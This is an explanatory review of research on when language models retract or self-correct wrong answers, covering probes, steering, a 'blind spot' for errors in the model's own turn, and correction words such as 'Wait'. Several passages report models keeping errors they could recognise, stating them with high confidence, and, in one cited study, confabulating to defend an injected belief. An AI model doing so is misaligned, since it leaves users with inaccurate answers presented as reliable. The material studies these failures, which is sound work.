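# Self-correction and retraction by language models: what triggers it and whether it tracks knowledge

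## What counts as a retraction and what counts as knowing

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the text before it, including what the model has just written. An ordinary chat model cannot delete a mistake, so it can only correct one by writing more, such as "actually, that's not right". Models sometimes write such corrections unprompted. They also switch answers when a user objects, and they can classify the same sentence as true in one setting and not true in another.

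When a chatbot takes back an answer, people conclude that the answer was wrong, and they feel reassured when it keeps one after being challenged. Both conclusions are sound only if retractions track what the model knows. That is hard to check, partly because researchers use "self-correction" for several different things and have no agreed way of establishing what a language model knows.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) uses requests that show why it is hard to say what a model knows. When asked to name a politician born in New York City, a model answers "Hillary Clinton". When asked for Clinton's birthplace in a fresh conversation, the same model answers Chicago, which is correct and rules out its first answer.

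### Four kinds of taking back

A retraction is a statement by the model that something it has just stated is wrong or does not meet the request. For example, after answering "Hillary Clinton", the model might add that she comes from Chicago and so does not fit the request. It need not offer another answer. To study this, Yang and Jia use a prefill, which means they put the words "Hillary Clinton" in the model's own turn and let the model continue from there. A second language model then judges whether the continuation contains a retraction. The criterion is fairly lenient. In one example from the judge's instructions, the model is asked for a football manager born in Sydney and names Guus Hiddink, adding that he comes from Melbourne, near Sydney. This counts as a retraction even though the model never calls its answer wrong. Hiddink actually comes from the Netherlands, but this does not affect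 the verdict because Yang and Jia tell the judge to look only at what the model wrote.

If the model rejects Clinton and then names Theodore Roosevelt, who does come from New York, it has self-corrected, meaning it has retracted an answer and given a new one. Much of the literature uses "self-correction" more broadly. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, applies the term to any procedure in which language models refine a model's response while it is in use, possibly with outside tools. The procedure typically has three stages: a first response, feedback on it, and a refined response. The feedback may come from the model itself, which the survey calls intrinsic self-correction, or from a search engine, a program that runs code, or a person. Under this definition, a model that stops itself mid-answer and a model that reads an error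 message from a code interpreter are both self-correcting. The two cases are very different for a question about knowledge, because the interpreter may supply the information the model lacked.

An answer change happens when a model gives a different answer after a user challenges it or asks it to check. For example, a model answers a question about politicians' birthplaces with Clinton, the user writes "Are you sure?", and the model switches to Roosevelt. It may apologize, or it may not mention Clinton at all. The challenge hints that the first answer was wrong, so the model may switch more because of the hint than because of anything it knows about birthplaces.

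Belief withdrawal is the odd one out, and it concerns true statements only. Suppose a researcher shows the model the sentence "Hillary Clinton comes from Chicago" and asks whether it is true, false or neither. The model picks "true". In a new run the researcher puts a list of claims about invented places in front of the same question, and now the model picks "neither". Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, call this an epistemic retraction, though the model has taken nothing back in words and never sees its earlier verdict. (Their own statements concern cities, medical treatments and word meanings.)

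| | Who starts it | Is the earlier statement in view? | What shows the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction | Usually the model | Yes | Words that reject the statement |
| Self-correction | Usually the model | Yes | Words that reject it, plus a new answer |
| Answer change | The user | Usually, though experimenters can hide it | A different answer, with or without an admission |
| Belief withdrawal | The researcher, by changing the surrounding text | No | Only a difference between two runs |

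The question of who starts a correction comes from conversation analysis, which studies recordings of everyday speech. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) distinguished the person who initiates a repair from the person who carries it out. In one of their transcripts, a speaker asks whether Al is here today and Dan says yes. Roger asks, "He is?", and Dan amends his answer to "Well he was." Dan repairs his own statement, but Roger initiates the repair. A model that drops Clinton after "Are you sure?" is in Dan's position. Separating initiation from outcome also allows for a repair that somebody starts and nobody finishes, which roughly describes a retraction without a replacement.

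Schegloff and his co-authors preferred the term "repair" to "correction" because people often revise what they are saying when there is no audible error, as when a speaker breaks off "the bell" to say "the doorbell", and they also let obvious errors pass. So a revision, whether by a person or a machine, is poor evidence that the original was wrong.

Whether a model can see its earlier answer affects how often it changes that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then passed on advice from a fictitious second model and asked for a final choice. They left the model's first answer visible in half the conditions and overwrote it with "xx" in the other half. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its answer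 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. Its stored facts about latitude were the same throughout. Some of the changes in the hidden condition are noise, because the experimenters sampled the answers with some randomness and a model asked twice will sometimes choose differently. But the comparison shows that a model can stand by an answer for reasons that have little to do with whether the answer is right.

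### Four ways to measure knowledge

Philosophers have long disagreed about what knowledge is. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) gives the usual starting point, which is that a belief represents something as true, whether or not it is, while knowledge requires a true belief held on adequate grounds. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) adapts five philosophical definitions to language models. One of them, from the philosopher Sartwell, requires only true belief, without grounds, but a belief must be part of a system of related beliefs, so a lucky guess does not qualify. Experiments on retraction rarely check for anything like that and instead rely on one of four stand-ins.

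The simplest way to test what a model knows is to ask it directly in a fresh conversation, where its earlier answer cannot influence the reply. Yang and Jia ask questions such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and keep a wrong answer for their test only if the model's replies show that the answer does not meet the original request. Under this method, a model's stored knowledge is whatever it can state correctly when asked. The test is easy to run and its results are easy to understand, but it relies on a single reply. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, point out that replies vary with the phrasing of the question and the procedure for picking tokens, so a single reply cannot prove either ignorance or full knowledge. Results also depend on the direction of the question, since models find it easier to name a celebrity's parent than to name the celebrity when given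 the parent. Yang and Jia draw one of their two sets of questions from the harder direction.

A model could also know enough to retract a wrong answer without knowing the right one, which it needs for a self-correction. For example, knowing that Clinton is from Chicago is enough to reject Clinton as an answer, but it doesn't provide the name of a politician from New York.

**Token probability.** At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which researchers can read. For a multiple-choice question, Kumaran and colleagues compare the scores for "a" and "b" where the answer is due, then rescale them so that stated confidence is closer to actual accuracy. For a free answer, researchers usually multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. This measures how likely the model is to write an answer, not how good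 the answer is. A correct answer scores low if its wording is unusual, and long answers also score low because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one.

Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When then asked whether each candidate answer was correct, it gave the word "True" a probability of 0.98 for "Volvo Buses", but also for the wrong answer, "BMW Group".

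One way to compare methods of scoring answers is to define knowledge by ranking. Each correct answer to a question is paired with each plausible wrong one, and knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The Volvo question has two correct and four wrong candidates, which make eight pairs. Token probability scores the correct answer higher in three of them, and the "True" method does so in five.

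**Probes.** The third method ranks all eight properly, using the model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token as the model processes text. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, each of the 32 layers produces 4,096 numbers per token. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property, in this case whether an answer is correct. Across three open models and about 1,700 questions, Gekhman and colleagues measured 40% more knowledge on average with a probe than with the best method using token probabilities. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not written it once in 1,000 tries.

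Other work gives reasons to be careful about concluding that models know much more than they show. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task from its training examples without revealing anything about what the model encodes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that a truth probe may be tracking coherence or likelihood, in which case a plausible falsehood could pass for a truth. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives the strongest reason for caution. In the usual set-up, where models generate their own answers, it found that a baseline using ten features of the visible answer text did as well as probes or better. A probe that beats token probabilities may therefore do so by using surface clues in the wording. The same paper describes a cleaner test, in which an ant moves about a grid and the model reads a proposed final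 position. A control that saw only the position scored exactly at chance, 0.500. A probe scored 0.70 on short paths, which the model can partly compute, and 0.58 on paths too long for it to follow.

Even a sound probe measures only one moment in one text. Here, the model's "momentary belief" about an answer means the probe's classifier output just after the model has written that answer. In Yang and Jia's experiments, this belief often disagreed with stored knowledge. It can also change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* reports fitting a probe on the first answer, freezing it, and tracking its output after the user's next message. On Qwen2.5-7B, the output moved with the answer the model kept.

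**The same error from a user.** Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, takes a different route. He writes an error, for instance that 1 + 1 is 3, and places it once in the model's own turn as a prefill and once in the user's message. If the model corrects the user but lets the same error stand as its own, it can hardly have lacked the arithmetic. In the running example, the user would propose Clinton as a New Yorker and the model would object. Tsui expresses the gap as a "blind spot":

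blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 20% of the time when the error is in its own turn, its blind spot is 0.75. Failing to correct the user's error is weaker evidence about what the model knows, because the model may not know better, or may know better and go along with the user anyway. The formula also compares two averages, so by itself it does not show that the model could have caught any particular error it left uncorrected. Moving the error to the user's message also gives the model a fresh turn to reply in, and Tsui acknowledges that he cannot separate the effect of the new turn from that of the change of speaker.

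### What tracking would look like

For retraction to track knowledge, a model must retract the wrong answers it could recognise as wrong and keep the right ones. Recall measures the first condition, as the share of all wrong answers in the test that the model retracts. Precision, the share of retracted answers that were actually wrong, bears on the second. If a model gives 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, then retracts 25 of the wrong and 3 of the right, its recall is 25% and its precision is 89%. Its retractions are usually correct, but it leaves most of its wrong answers in place. If it retracted all 200 answers, its recall would be 100%, but its precision would be 50%, no better than retracting answers at random.

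Recall means little here unless the model could recognise the wrong answers as wrong, so Yang and Jia filter their wrong answers with direct questions. Precision depends on the ratio of wrong to right answers. Two of their test sets contain 1,000 wrong answers each but only 142 and 209 right ones. A model that retracted at random would reach a precision of about 88% on one and 83% on the other, so high precision on these sets is less impressive than it sounds.

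Dies and colleagues measure belief withdrawal only on true statements that the model first judged true. Their rates therefore help show whether a model keeps correct judgements when the context changes, but not whether it withdraws wrong ones.

Many studies also measure how well a score, such as a probe's reading, predicts retraction. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen retracted answer above a randomly chosen kept one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score does no better than chance. In Yang and Jia's test, the model's uncertainty over the tokens of its answer predicted retraction with an AUROC of only 0.518.

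A good predictor of retraction need not be a cause, so researchers test for causation with steering. They add a chosen vector, or list of numbers, to the model's activations while it runs and see whether its behaviour changes. Yang and Jia subtracted the average activations after incorrect answers from the average after correct ones, then added or subtracted the result at the last token of a new answer. Adding it made retraction less frequent and subtracting it made retraction more frequent, which is good evidence that momentary belief helps determine whether a model retracts. But momentary belief can differ from stored knowledge, as when a model gives Clinton's birthplace correctly and still doesn't retract its claim that she is a New Yorker. A model whose retractions closely follow its momentary beliefs could therefore still fail both halves of the test.

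## Unprompted retraction and what the model believes as it writes

Yang and Jia tested each model only on wrong answers that it contradicts when asked about them separately, so that ignorance could not explain a failure to retract. When one of these answers appears in the model's own turn, the model usually does not retract it.

### How often models take back a wrong answer

Yang and Jia use two sets of questions that models often get wrong. They built the first from Wikidata, a public database of facts, by pairing professions with cities, as in "Name a writer who was born in Oran, Algeria." Questions in the second set, Celebrity, ask for a famous child of a given parent, as in "Name a child of Joe Jackson."

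Each model is tested on wrong answers sampled from its own outputs and then filtered with follow-up questions.

The models produced so few right answers that the researchers added correct names themselves, provided the model could answer the follow-up questions about them. So the test includes right answers that the model might never have given.

Llama 3.1 8B retracted 25.8% of its wrong answers on the Wikidata questions, with a precision of 90.1%. The test has 1,202 examples, about half of them wrong, so these rates fit 155 wrong answers retracted and 17 right ones. The same arithmetic gives counts for the other tests:

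| Model and questions | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wikidata | 155 of 601 (25.8%) | 17 of 601 (2.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Celebrity | 61 of 413 (14.8%) | 18 of 413 (4.4%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Wikidata | 60 of 536 (11.2%) | 8 of 536 (1.5%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Celebrity | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |
| Olmo 2 7B, Wikidata | 83 of 630 (13.2%) | 1 of 630 (0.2%) |
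| Olmo 2 7B, Celebrity | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 2 of 209 (1.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Wikidata | 1,191 of 2,246 (53.0%) | 114 of 2,246 (5.1%) |

On the Wikidata questions, a retraction is good evidence that the answer was wrong, but answers the model doesn't retract are often wrong too. Llama 3.1 8B kept 1,030 answers, and 446 of them (43%) were wrong. The larger Llama retracted about twice the share of its wrong answers that the 8B model did, but it also retracted right answers nearly twice as often. Olmo's precision on Celebrity was 88%, barely above the 83% that random retraction would achieve.

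These questions are unusually hard, but models also make such avoidable errors on ordinary ones. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used a stricter standard of knowledge, requiring a model to answer a trivia question correctly six times out of six. When they then asked the same questions with different text around them, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters got between 3% and 14% wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and accurate.

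Simhi and colleagues steered the models towards truthful answers to check that these errors differed from those caused by ignorance. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions that the model had missed all six times. This supports the distinction on average, but most errors of both kinds remained, so steering can't be used to identify which kind a particular error is.

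What counts as knowledge matters a good deal here. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term "semantic illusion" for a wrong answer to a question that the model gets right under at least one equivalent wording. One lucky guess would meet that definition. Yang and Jia's standard requires the model to know only facts that rule out the wrong answer.

### Belief predicts retraction better than correctness does

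The low recall has two obvious explanations. The model may register that Clinton is a wrong answer without mentioning it, or it may treat the answer as correct while writing it, despite the information it has about her birthplace.

Yang and Jia used probes to choose between these explanations. They took 2,400 answers to general-knowledge and science questions, half of them correct and half incorrect, with the incorrect ones written by GPT-4 Turbo. At each layer of the model, they trained a linear probe on the activations after the answer to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. None of the training labels concerned retraction. They then ran the probes on the prefilled Wikidata and Celebrity answers.

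The probes separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, though wrong answers should have scored lower if the model internally represented its errors. The scores were much better at predicting whether the model would go on to retract an answer, with lower scores for those it retracted. This predictive power appeared in the middle layers. Qwen and Olmo also showed it on the Wikidata questions, but they retracted too rarely on Celebrity for a useful test.

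The result also held in Llama 3.1 70B, but more weakly. For that model, Yang and Jia trained the probes on 8,000 examples from ten datasets, and the best predictions came from layers 29 to 35 of 80.

So just after the model writes a wrong answer, its activations may resemble those that follow a correct one. Yang and Jia connect this gap between momentary belief and stored knowledge to a known weakness of language models, which can often recall a fact when asked but fail to use it in another task.

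A low belief score is different from uncertainty. A model is uncertain when it spreads probability over several answers, and it can do that without treating any of them as wrong. Yang and Jia tried three measures of uncertainty on Llama 3.1 8B:

- The average entropy over the tokens of the answer, which is high when many next tokens have similar probabilities. It predicted retraction with an AUROC of 0.518.
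- The share of five sampled answers that differed from the answer in question, which reached 0.533.
- The entropy across the five sampled answers, which measures how unsettled the model is about the question as a whole. It reached 0.505.

All three are close to chance. The make-up of the test may have lowered the second figure. A right name supplied by the researchers may not appear among the model's five samples, so it would be rated highly uncertain, even though the model almost never retracts right answers.

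A later experiment avoids this problem by looking only at errors the model made itself. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B to check its own trivia answers. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities were slightly worse than chance at predicting which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.481). The confidence the model stated in words was a better predictor (0.737). Token probabilities therefore seem to be a poor guide to which errors a model will admit, although other forms of confidence can be useful.

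Part of the reason may be that models often produce errors with high certainty even when they have the knowledge to avoid them. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) set a certainty threshold for each model that best separated its wrong answers from its right ones. Between 10% and 40% of errors made despite knowledge were above this threshold. Training models to follow instructions made this worse. In one comparison, about a fifth of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

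### What happens when researchers change the belief

Yang and Jia used steering to test whether belief also affects retraction. For Llama 3.1 8B, they steered layers 6 to 14, only at the last token of the answer. They chose the weakest setting that worked on ten wrong answers and still gave natural text. Stronger settings produced odd continuations, such as "nor" after every name.

In one case, a model named Sterling K. Brown as a television actor born in Johannesburg. After being steered towards disbelief, it wrote that he isn't from Johannesburg and named Sharlto Copley instead.

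An intervention can raise recall in two ways. The model may get better at telling wrong answers from right ones, or it may become readier to reject any answer. A measure from signal detection theory, d′ ("d-prime"), helps separate these:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers retracted) − z(share of right answers retracted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A model that retracts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a d′ of 0, however often it retracts. The counts and d′ values below follow from the published rates for Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikidata questions.

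| Condition | Wrong retracted (of 601) | Right retracted (of 601) | Recall | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 17 | 0.258 | 0.901 | 1.26 |
| Steered towards disbelief | 557 | 523 | 0.927 | 0.516 | 0.32 |
| Steered towards belief | 4 | 0 | 0.007 | 1.000 | – |
| "is" added after the answer | 345 | 73 | 0.574 | 0.825 | 1.35 |
| "is" added, steered towards belief | 193 | 3 | 0.321 | 0.985 | 2.11 |
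| Fine-tuned to retract | 508 | 142 | 0.845 | 0.782 | 1.73 |
| Steered according to a correctness probe | 446 | 108 | 0.742 | 0.805 | 1.57 |

Steering towards belief almost eliminated retraction. Steering towards disbelief made the model retract 93% of its wrong answers, but also 87% of its right ones. On the Celebrity set, it retracted more right answers (343 of 413) than wrong ones (317 of 413). Qwen and Olmo also retracted between 70% and 84% of their right answers on both sets.

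This is the clearest evidence that retraction follows belief even when the belief is mistaken. The model had correctly answered the follow-up questions about every right answer in the test, so it had the facts it needed to keep those answers. It usually retracted them anyway once the researchers had pushed its activations towards disbelief. This artificial push may be much stronger than anything that happens in normal use, so the result shows that momentary belief can override stored knowledge, but not how often it does so without steering.

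Yang and Jia built the steering vector from right and wrong answers in unrelated datasets, with no examples of retraction, which is evidence against the worry that it simply makes the model say "no". They also built a vector from retracted and kept Wikidata answers. This second vector should have been ideal for producing retractions, but it raised recall less than the first, to 73% on Wikidata and 66% on Celebrity, and led to unnatural text.

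Belief affects retraction partly through the next token, which can determine whether the model stops after its answer. A model that writes a full stop after "Hillary Clinton" and ends its turn cannot add that she comes from Chicago. Steering Llama towards belief made it stop more often, while steering it towards disbelief made it continue, often with the person's birthplace or profession.

To prevent early stopping, the researchers added "is" after the answer, so that the model had to continue from "Hillary Clinton is". Recall rose from 0.258 to 0.574. But d′ barely changed, from 1.26 to 1.35, so the model had mostly become more likely to retract in general, and it took back 73 right answers instead of 17. The improvement didn't carry over to other tests. On the Wikidata questions, adding "is" lowered recall slightly for Qwen (from 0.112 to 0.095) and nearly halved it for Olmo (from 0.132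 to 0.073). On Celebrity, it made little difference to any of the three models. A likely reason is that "is" prompts a short biography, which tends to mention where a person was born but not who their parents are.

The result of combining "is" with steering towards belief is more of a problem for the claim that models retract only what they disbelieve. Llama retracted 193 wrong answers and only three right ones, which is more wrong answers and fewer right ones than it retracted without intervention. The steering may have been too weak to overcome the effect of the added word. Or the model may have written out a fact, such as a birthplace, that contradicted the request, and the judge counted the mismatch as a retraction. In that case the retraction came from the text after the answer, regardless of what the model believed at the moment it answered.

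**Attention.** Yang and Jia also looked for the parts of the model that produce the effect. A language model uses attention to pass information between tokens. Attention weights determine how much a token draws on each earlier token, and value vectors contain the information it receives. Steering towards disbelief increased the model's attention weight on its answer, which suggested that models might fail to retract because they give too little weight to what they have just written.

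They tested this with patching, which copies one component from a steered run into an unsteered one. With "is" added, patching the value vectors alone raised recall to 0.978, about the same as full steering (0.972). Patching the attention weights raised it only from 0.574 to 0.594. The effect therefore seems to depend much more on how the model represents the answer than on how strongly it attends to it. However, the comparison is uneven because they patched value vectors in every layer but attention weights in only 48 heads. Without "is", patching the value vectors reproduced only part of the effect, with a recall of 0.544 compared with 0.927 for full steering. The rest of the effect probably comes from whether the model stops or continues.

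Fine-tuning can also teach models to retract. The researchers trained Llama on 1,934 Wikidata examples, adding "is the correct answer" to right answers and "is not the correct answer" to wrong ones. Recall on the test questions rose to 0.845, while precision fell to 0.782. The fall in precision understates how many more right answers the trained model rejects: 142 of 601, or 24%, compared with 3% before. Still, d′ rose from 1.26 to 1.73, so the model did get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

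The original probes, without retraining, also separated right from wrong answers better after the fine-tuning. The original steering vector still worked too. Pushing the fine-tuned model towards disbelief made it reject every wrong answer and almost every right one. Yang and Jia conclude that fine-tuning made the model's beliefs more accurate and left the link from belief to retraction in place. Because the training and test questions had the same form, the experiment can't show that the model would admit other kinds of errors.

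The last row of the table comes from a method without fine-tuning. A second probe, trained on the model's own right and wrong answers, estimates whether an answer is correct. The researchers then steer the model towards disbelief if the probe classifies the answer as wrong and towards belief if right. This probe was 81.9% accurate on questions like those in its training set. So the activations hold some evidence about correctness, but that evidence has little effect on whether the model retracts.

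### Whether the probe reads belief

Everything so far depends on calling the probe's output a "belief". Yang and Jia trained the probe to recognise correct answers, found that it did this badly on new questions, and then interpreted its output as a measure of what the model believes. A sceptic could say that the probe simply failed to generalise.

The choice of right answers gives the sceptic some support. Models generated the wrong answers themselves, while researchers supplied many of the right ones. A probe that responded partly to how likely the model was to generate an answer would overrate the wrong answers and underrate the right ones. It would look like a poor guide to correctness even if the model had no mistaken beliefs.

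Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, ran an experiment without this flaw. Lu sampled eight answers per question from four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and selected one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Each model then said whether it believed each answer was correct. The useful cases are those where the model rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one.

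Lu derived a direction from right and wrong answers using the same method as Yang and Jia's steering vector. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the model had seen the question about its belief. Lu then used the direction from maths questions to score answers about films, and the direction from film questions to score answers about maths. In all eight comparisons, the wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to score higher than the right ones it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874, so the direction followed the model's own verdict even though it was built only from truth labels.

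That fits Yang and Jia's interpretation well. But Lu used only answers on which the model gave a confident verdict, and did not test whether changing the activations would change that verdict. Lu also notes that the signal could reflect commitment to an answer as much as a check of its correctness. In one partial exception, Llama 3.1 8B had a separate direction that did follow actual correctness within maths questions.

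Lu's results also suggest that the gap between stored knowledge and momentary belief can be described more plainly as a difference between a model's answers to two questions. A model can correctly answer "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and still get "Is Hillary Clinton a correct answer?" wrong. The probe seems to follow the model's answer to the second question.

Nobody appears to have independently rerun Yang and Jia's experiments, and the closest later work is Kumaran and colleagues' study of Gemma 3 27B. When asked to check its answers, the model endorsed 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones (d′ = 1.67). A probe of its activations at the line break after the answer, before the instruction to check, predicted which errors the model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.892.

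They also tested for causation by replacing the answer with an averaged stand-in, which almost eliminated the model's ability to detect errors. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about 74% of that ability. Blanking out the line break in an otherwise normal run made no difference, because the last token of the answer, where Yang and Jia steer, carries the same information.

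Two groups using different models and methods found that a judgement forms right after the answer and affects what the model later says about that answer. The Gemma study is not a replication, because the model was asked to check its answers and may not have known the correct answer to many of the questions it got wrong.

A badly placed threshold could also explain low recall. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that answered "YES" to every question about whether something was valid, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. The gap between its scores for "YES" and "NO" still ranked valid cases above invalid ones at 0.887, where chance is 0.5. The scores contained the information, but the threshold for answering "NO" was far too high. When Llama has to continue from "is", recall jumps while d′ barely changes, which also suggests a threshold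 problem. Mistaken belief and reluctance to object could both contribute, and the probe results rule out only reluctance as the full explanation.

### Lenient judging, older models and short answers

The judge counts any admitted mismatch as a retraction. It agreed with a human on 77 of 80 examples and with GPT-4.1 mini on about 97% of several thousand, which suggests it is consistent but doesn't show whether the definition is too generous. In the Wikidata training set, 18% of the answers that the judge counted as retracted continue the name with a possessive, as if "Hillary Clinton" became "Hillary Clinton's friend" and the model went on to someone else. That hardly counts as admitting a mistake. A stricter definition would make retraction even rarer, which would strengthen the finding of low recall, but it could change how well belief predicts retraction.

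All the models date from 2024, and three of the four have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The 70B model shows that recall can improve with size, but the researchers probed that model without steering it. They left out reasoning models, which write long working before they answer and often retract statements along the way ("Wait, no").

Some evidence suggests that a changed internal state can mislead reasoning models too. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a case in which a model was asked for a haiku about a quark while the topic "antibiotic" was injected into its activations. When the model had to quote the request as a check, it quoted a request for a haiku about an antibiotic. In another case, a plain-text warning gave the true topic, but the model still repeated the injected one. As when Llama retracted correct answers,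 accurate information was available but had no effect.

Most of the experiments also involve answers of only a few words. Yang and Jia tested longer reasoning once, on 188 school maths problems that Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong. They steered the model towards disbelief at the first error and the nine tokens before it. In one problem, a computer restarts 40% of the way through a download and has to begin the download again. The model had calculated the time for the remaining 60%, but after steering it wrote that the computer had to download the whole file.

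When steered towards disbelief, the model solved 37.8% of the problems. Steering it towards belief should have entrenched the errors, but the model still solved 17.6%. Nearly half of the apparent benefit may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction, with the remaining 20 or so percentage points due to disbelief.

Longer replies may also reduce the influence of a model's initial state on whether it changes its answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) studied three small models after a user had pushed back on their answers. A probe trained to predict which wrong answers a model would correct could also predict which right answers it would abandon. When replies were short, this probe improved on predictions from the model's confidence by up to 0.08 in AUROC. With replies of up to 1,024 tokens, it gave no improvement. The probe used identical activations in both conditions, so the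 later reasoning must have made the difference. The link that Yang and Jia found may likewise be strongest when a model gives a name and can do little further reasoning.

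## Triggers in the text: who made the error, correction words and long reasoning

A language model is more likely to correct a mistake in the user's message than the same mistake in its own reply. Tsui's measure of this gap, the blind spot, averaged 64.5% over 14 open models, all of which he ran without long reasoning. For example, a model would score 64.5% if it reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 28.4% of the time when the error was in its own reply.

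### The same error in two places

Tsui used three sets of errors. The first has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as "the letter after A is C". For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into each of 1,313 solutions to school maths problems. The third has 448 maths solutions with mistakes that a language model made without being told to. The table gives the average share of cases in which the 14 models reached the right answer.

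| Where the error is | Trivial questions | School maths, inserted errors | Maths, real model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Own turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Own turn, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Own turn, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

The trivial questions are the best evidence that missing knowledge can't explain why models correct their own errors less often than the user's. Tsui separately tested Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, which corrected 99.7% of errors on these questions when they came from the user and 42.7% when they were in its own turn. The gap varies a lot between models, though. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%.

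Tsui then looked for the difference inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. He recorded the activations at the last token of each error, averaged them separately for errors in the model's turn and errors in the user's turn, and subtracted the user average from the model average. He calls the resulting vector the conversational-role direction. Subtracting it while a model processes an error in its own turn should make the activations more like those for a user's error.

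On the school maths problems, subtracting three times the vector raised Llama's success rate from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random vector of the same size left it at 1.9%. When the same errors appeared in the user's message, Llama's success rate was 65.2%, so steering closed a little over a third of the gap. The vector came from the school maths problems but also raised Llama's rate on the trivial questions, from 13.6% to 48.6%. Qwen improved less on the two maths sets, and on the trivial questions steering in the opposite direction helped it just as much.

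The model's internal record of whose turn it is affects whether it corrects an error, at least in these two models. But it can't be the only cause, because stronger steering didn't close the rest of the gap. With five times the vector, Llama's correction rate on the trivial questions fell back to 27.3%, and it sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to someone else's message.

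Errors that researchers insert are a poor guide to how often this matters in ordinary use. Tsui also took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B had both the lowest rate, on 138 maths errors, and the highest, on 130 factual errors.

Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. A model may notice a mistake and still not find the right answer, which he counts as a failure. But a second attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds by luck, so a few of the successes may not come from noticing the error. Either way, roughly nine in ten of these errors remained uncorrected after the change of speaker.

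The difference from the inserted errors is not very surprising, because GPT-4.1 put its mistakes into problems that the models could often solve, whereas a model's own mistakes tend to be on problems it finds hard. Success rates on one collection of maths errors rose from 6–10% to 10–13% when Tsui left out two sources of olympiad-level problems. The blind spot is therefore a real failure to use knowledge, but it probably accounts for a minority of the mistakes that models do not correct.

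### Correction words

Adding "Wait" after an error in the model's own turn reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the trivial questions, models then corrected their own errors more often than they had corrected users' errors.

Tsui suggests that "Wait" works because models learn from ordinary text that such words tend to come before a second look. The word doesn't seem to work by making the model treat its answer as the user's. It moved the activations along the conversational-role direction by the equivalent of subtracting only 0.09 times the vector in Llama and 0.01 times in Qwen, while steering had needed two or three times the vector to have much effect.

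If so, models that rarely write these words will miss the benefit. Tsui counted how often seven of them ("Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm") appear in datasets that developers use to train chat models. In five general datasets, the median example had none and the 95th percentile had one. In two datasets of reasoning written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning examples are much longer, which partly explains the difference, and "But" and "However" have many uses besides correction.

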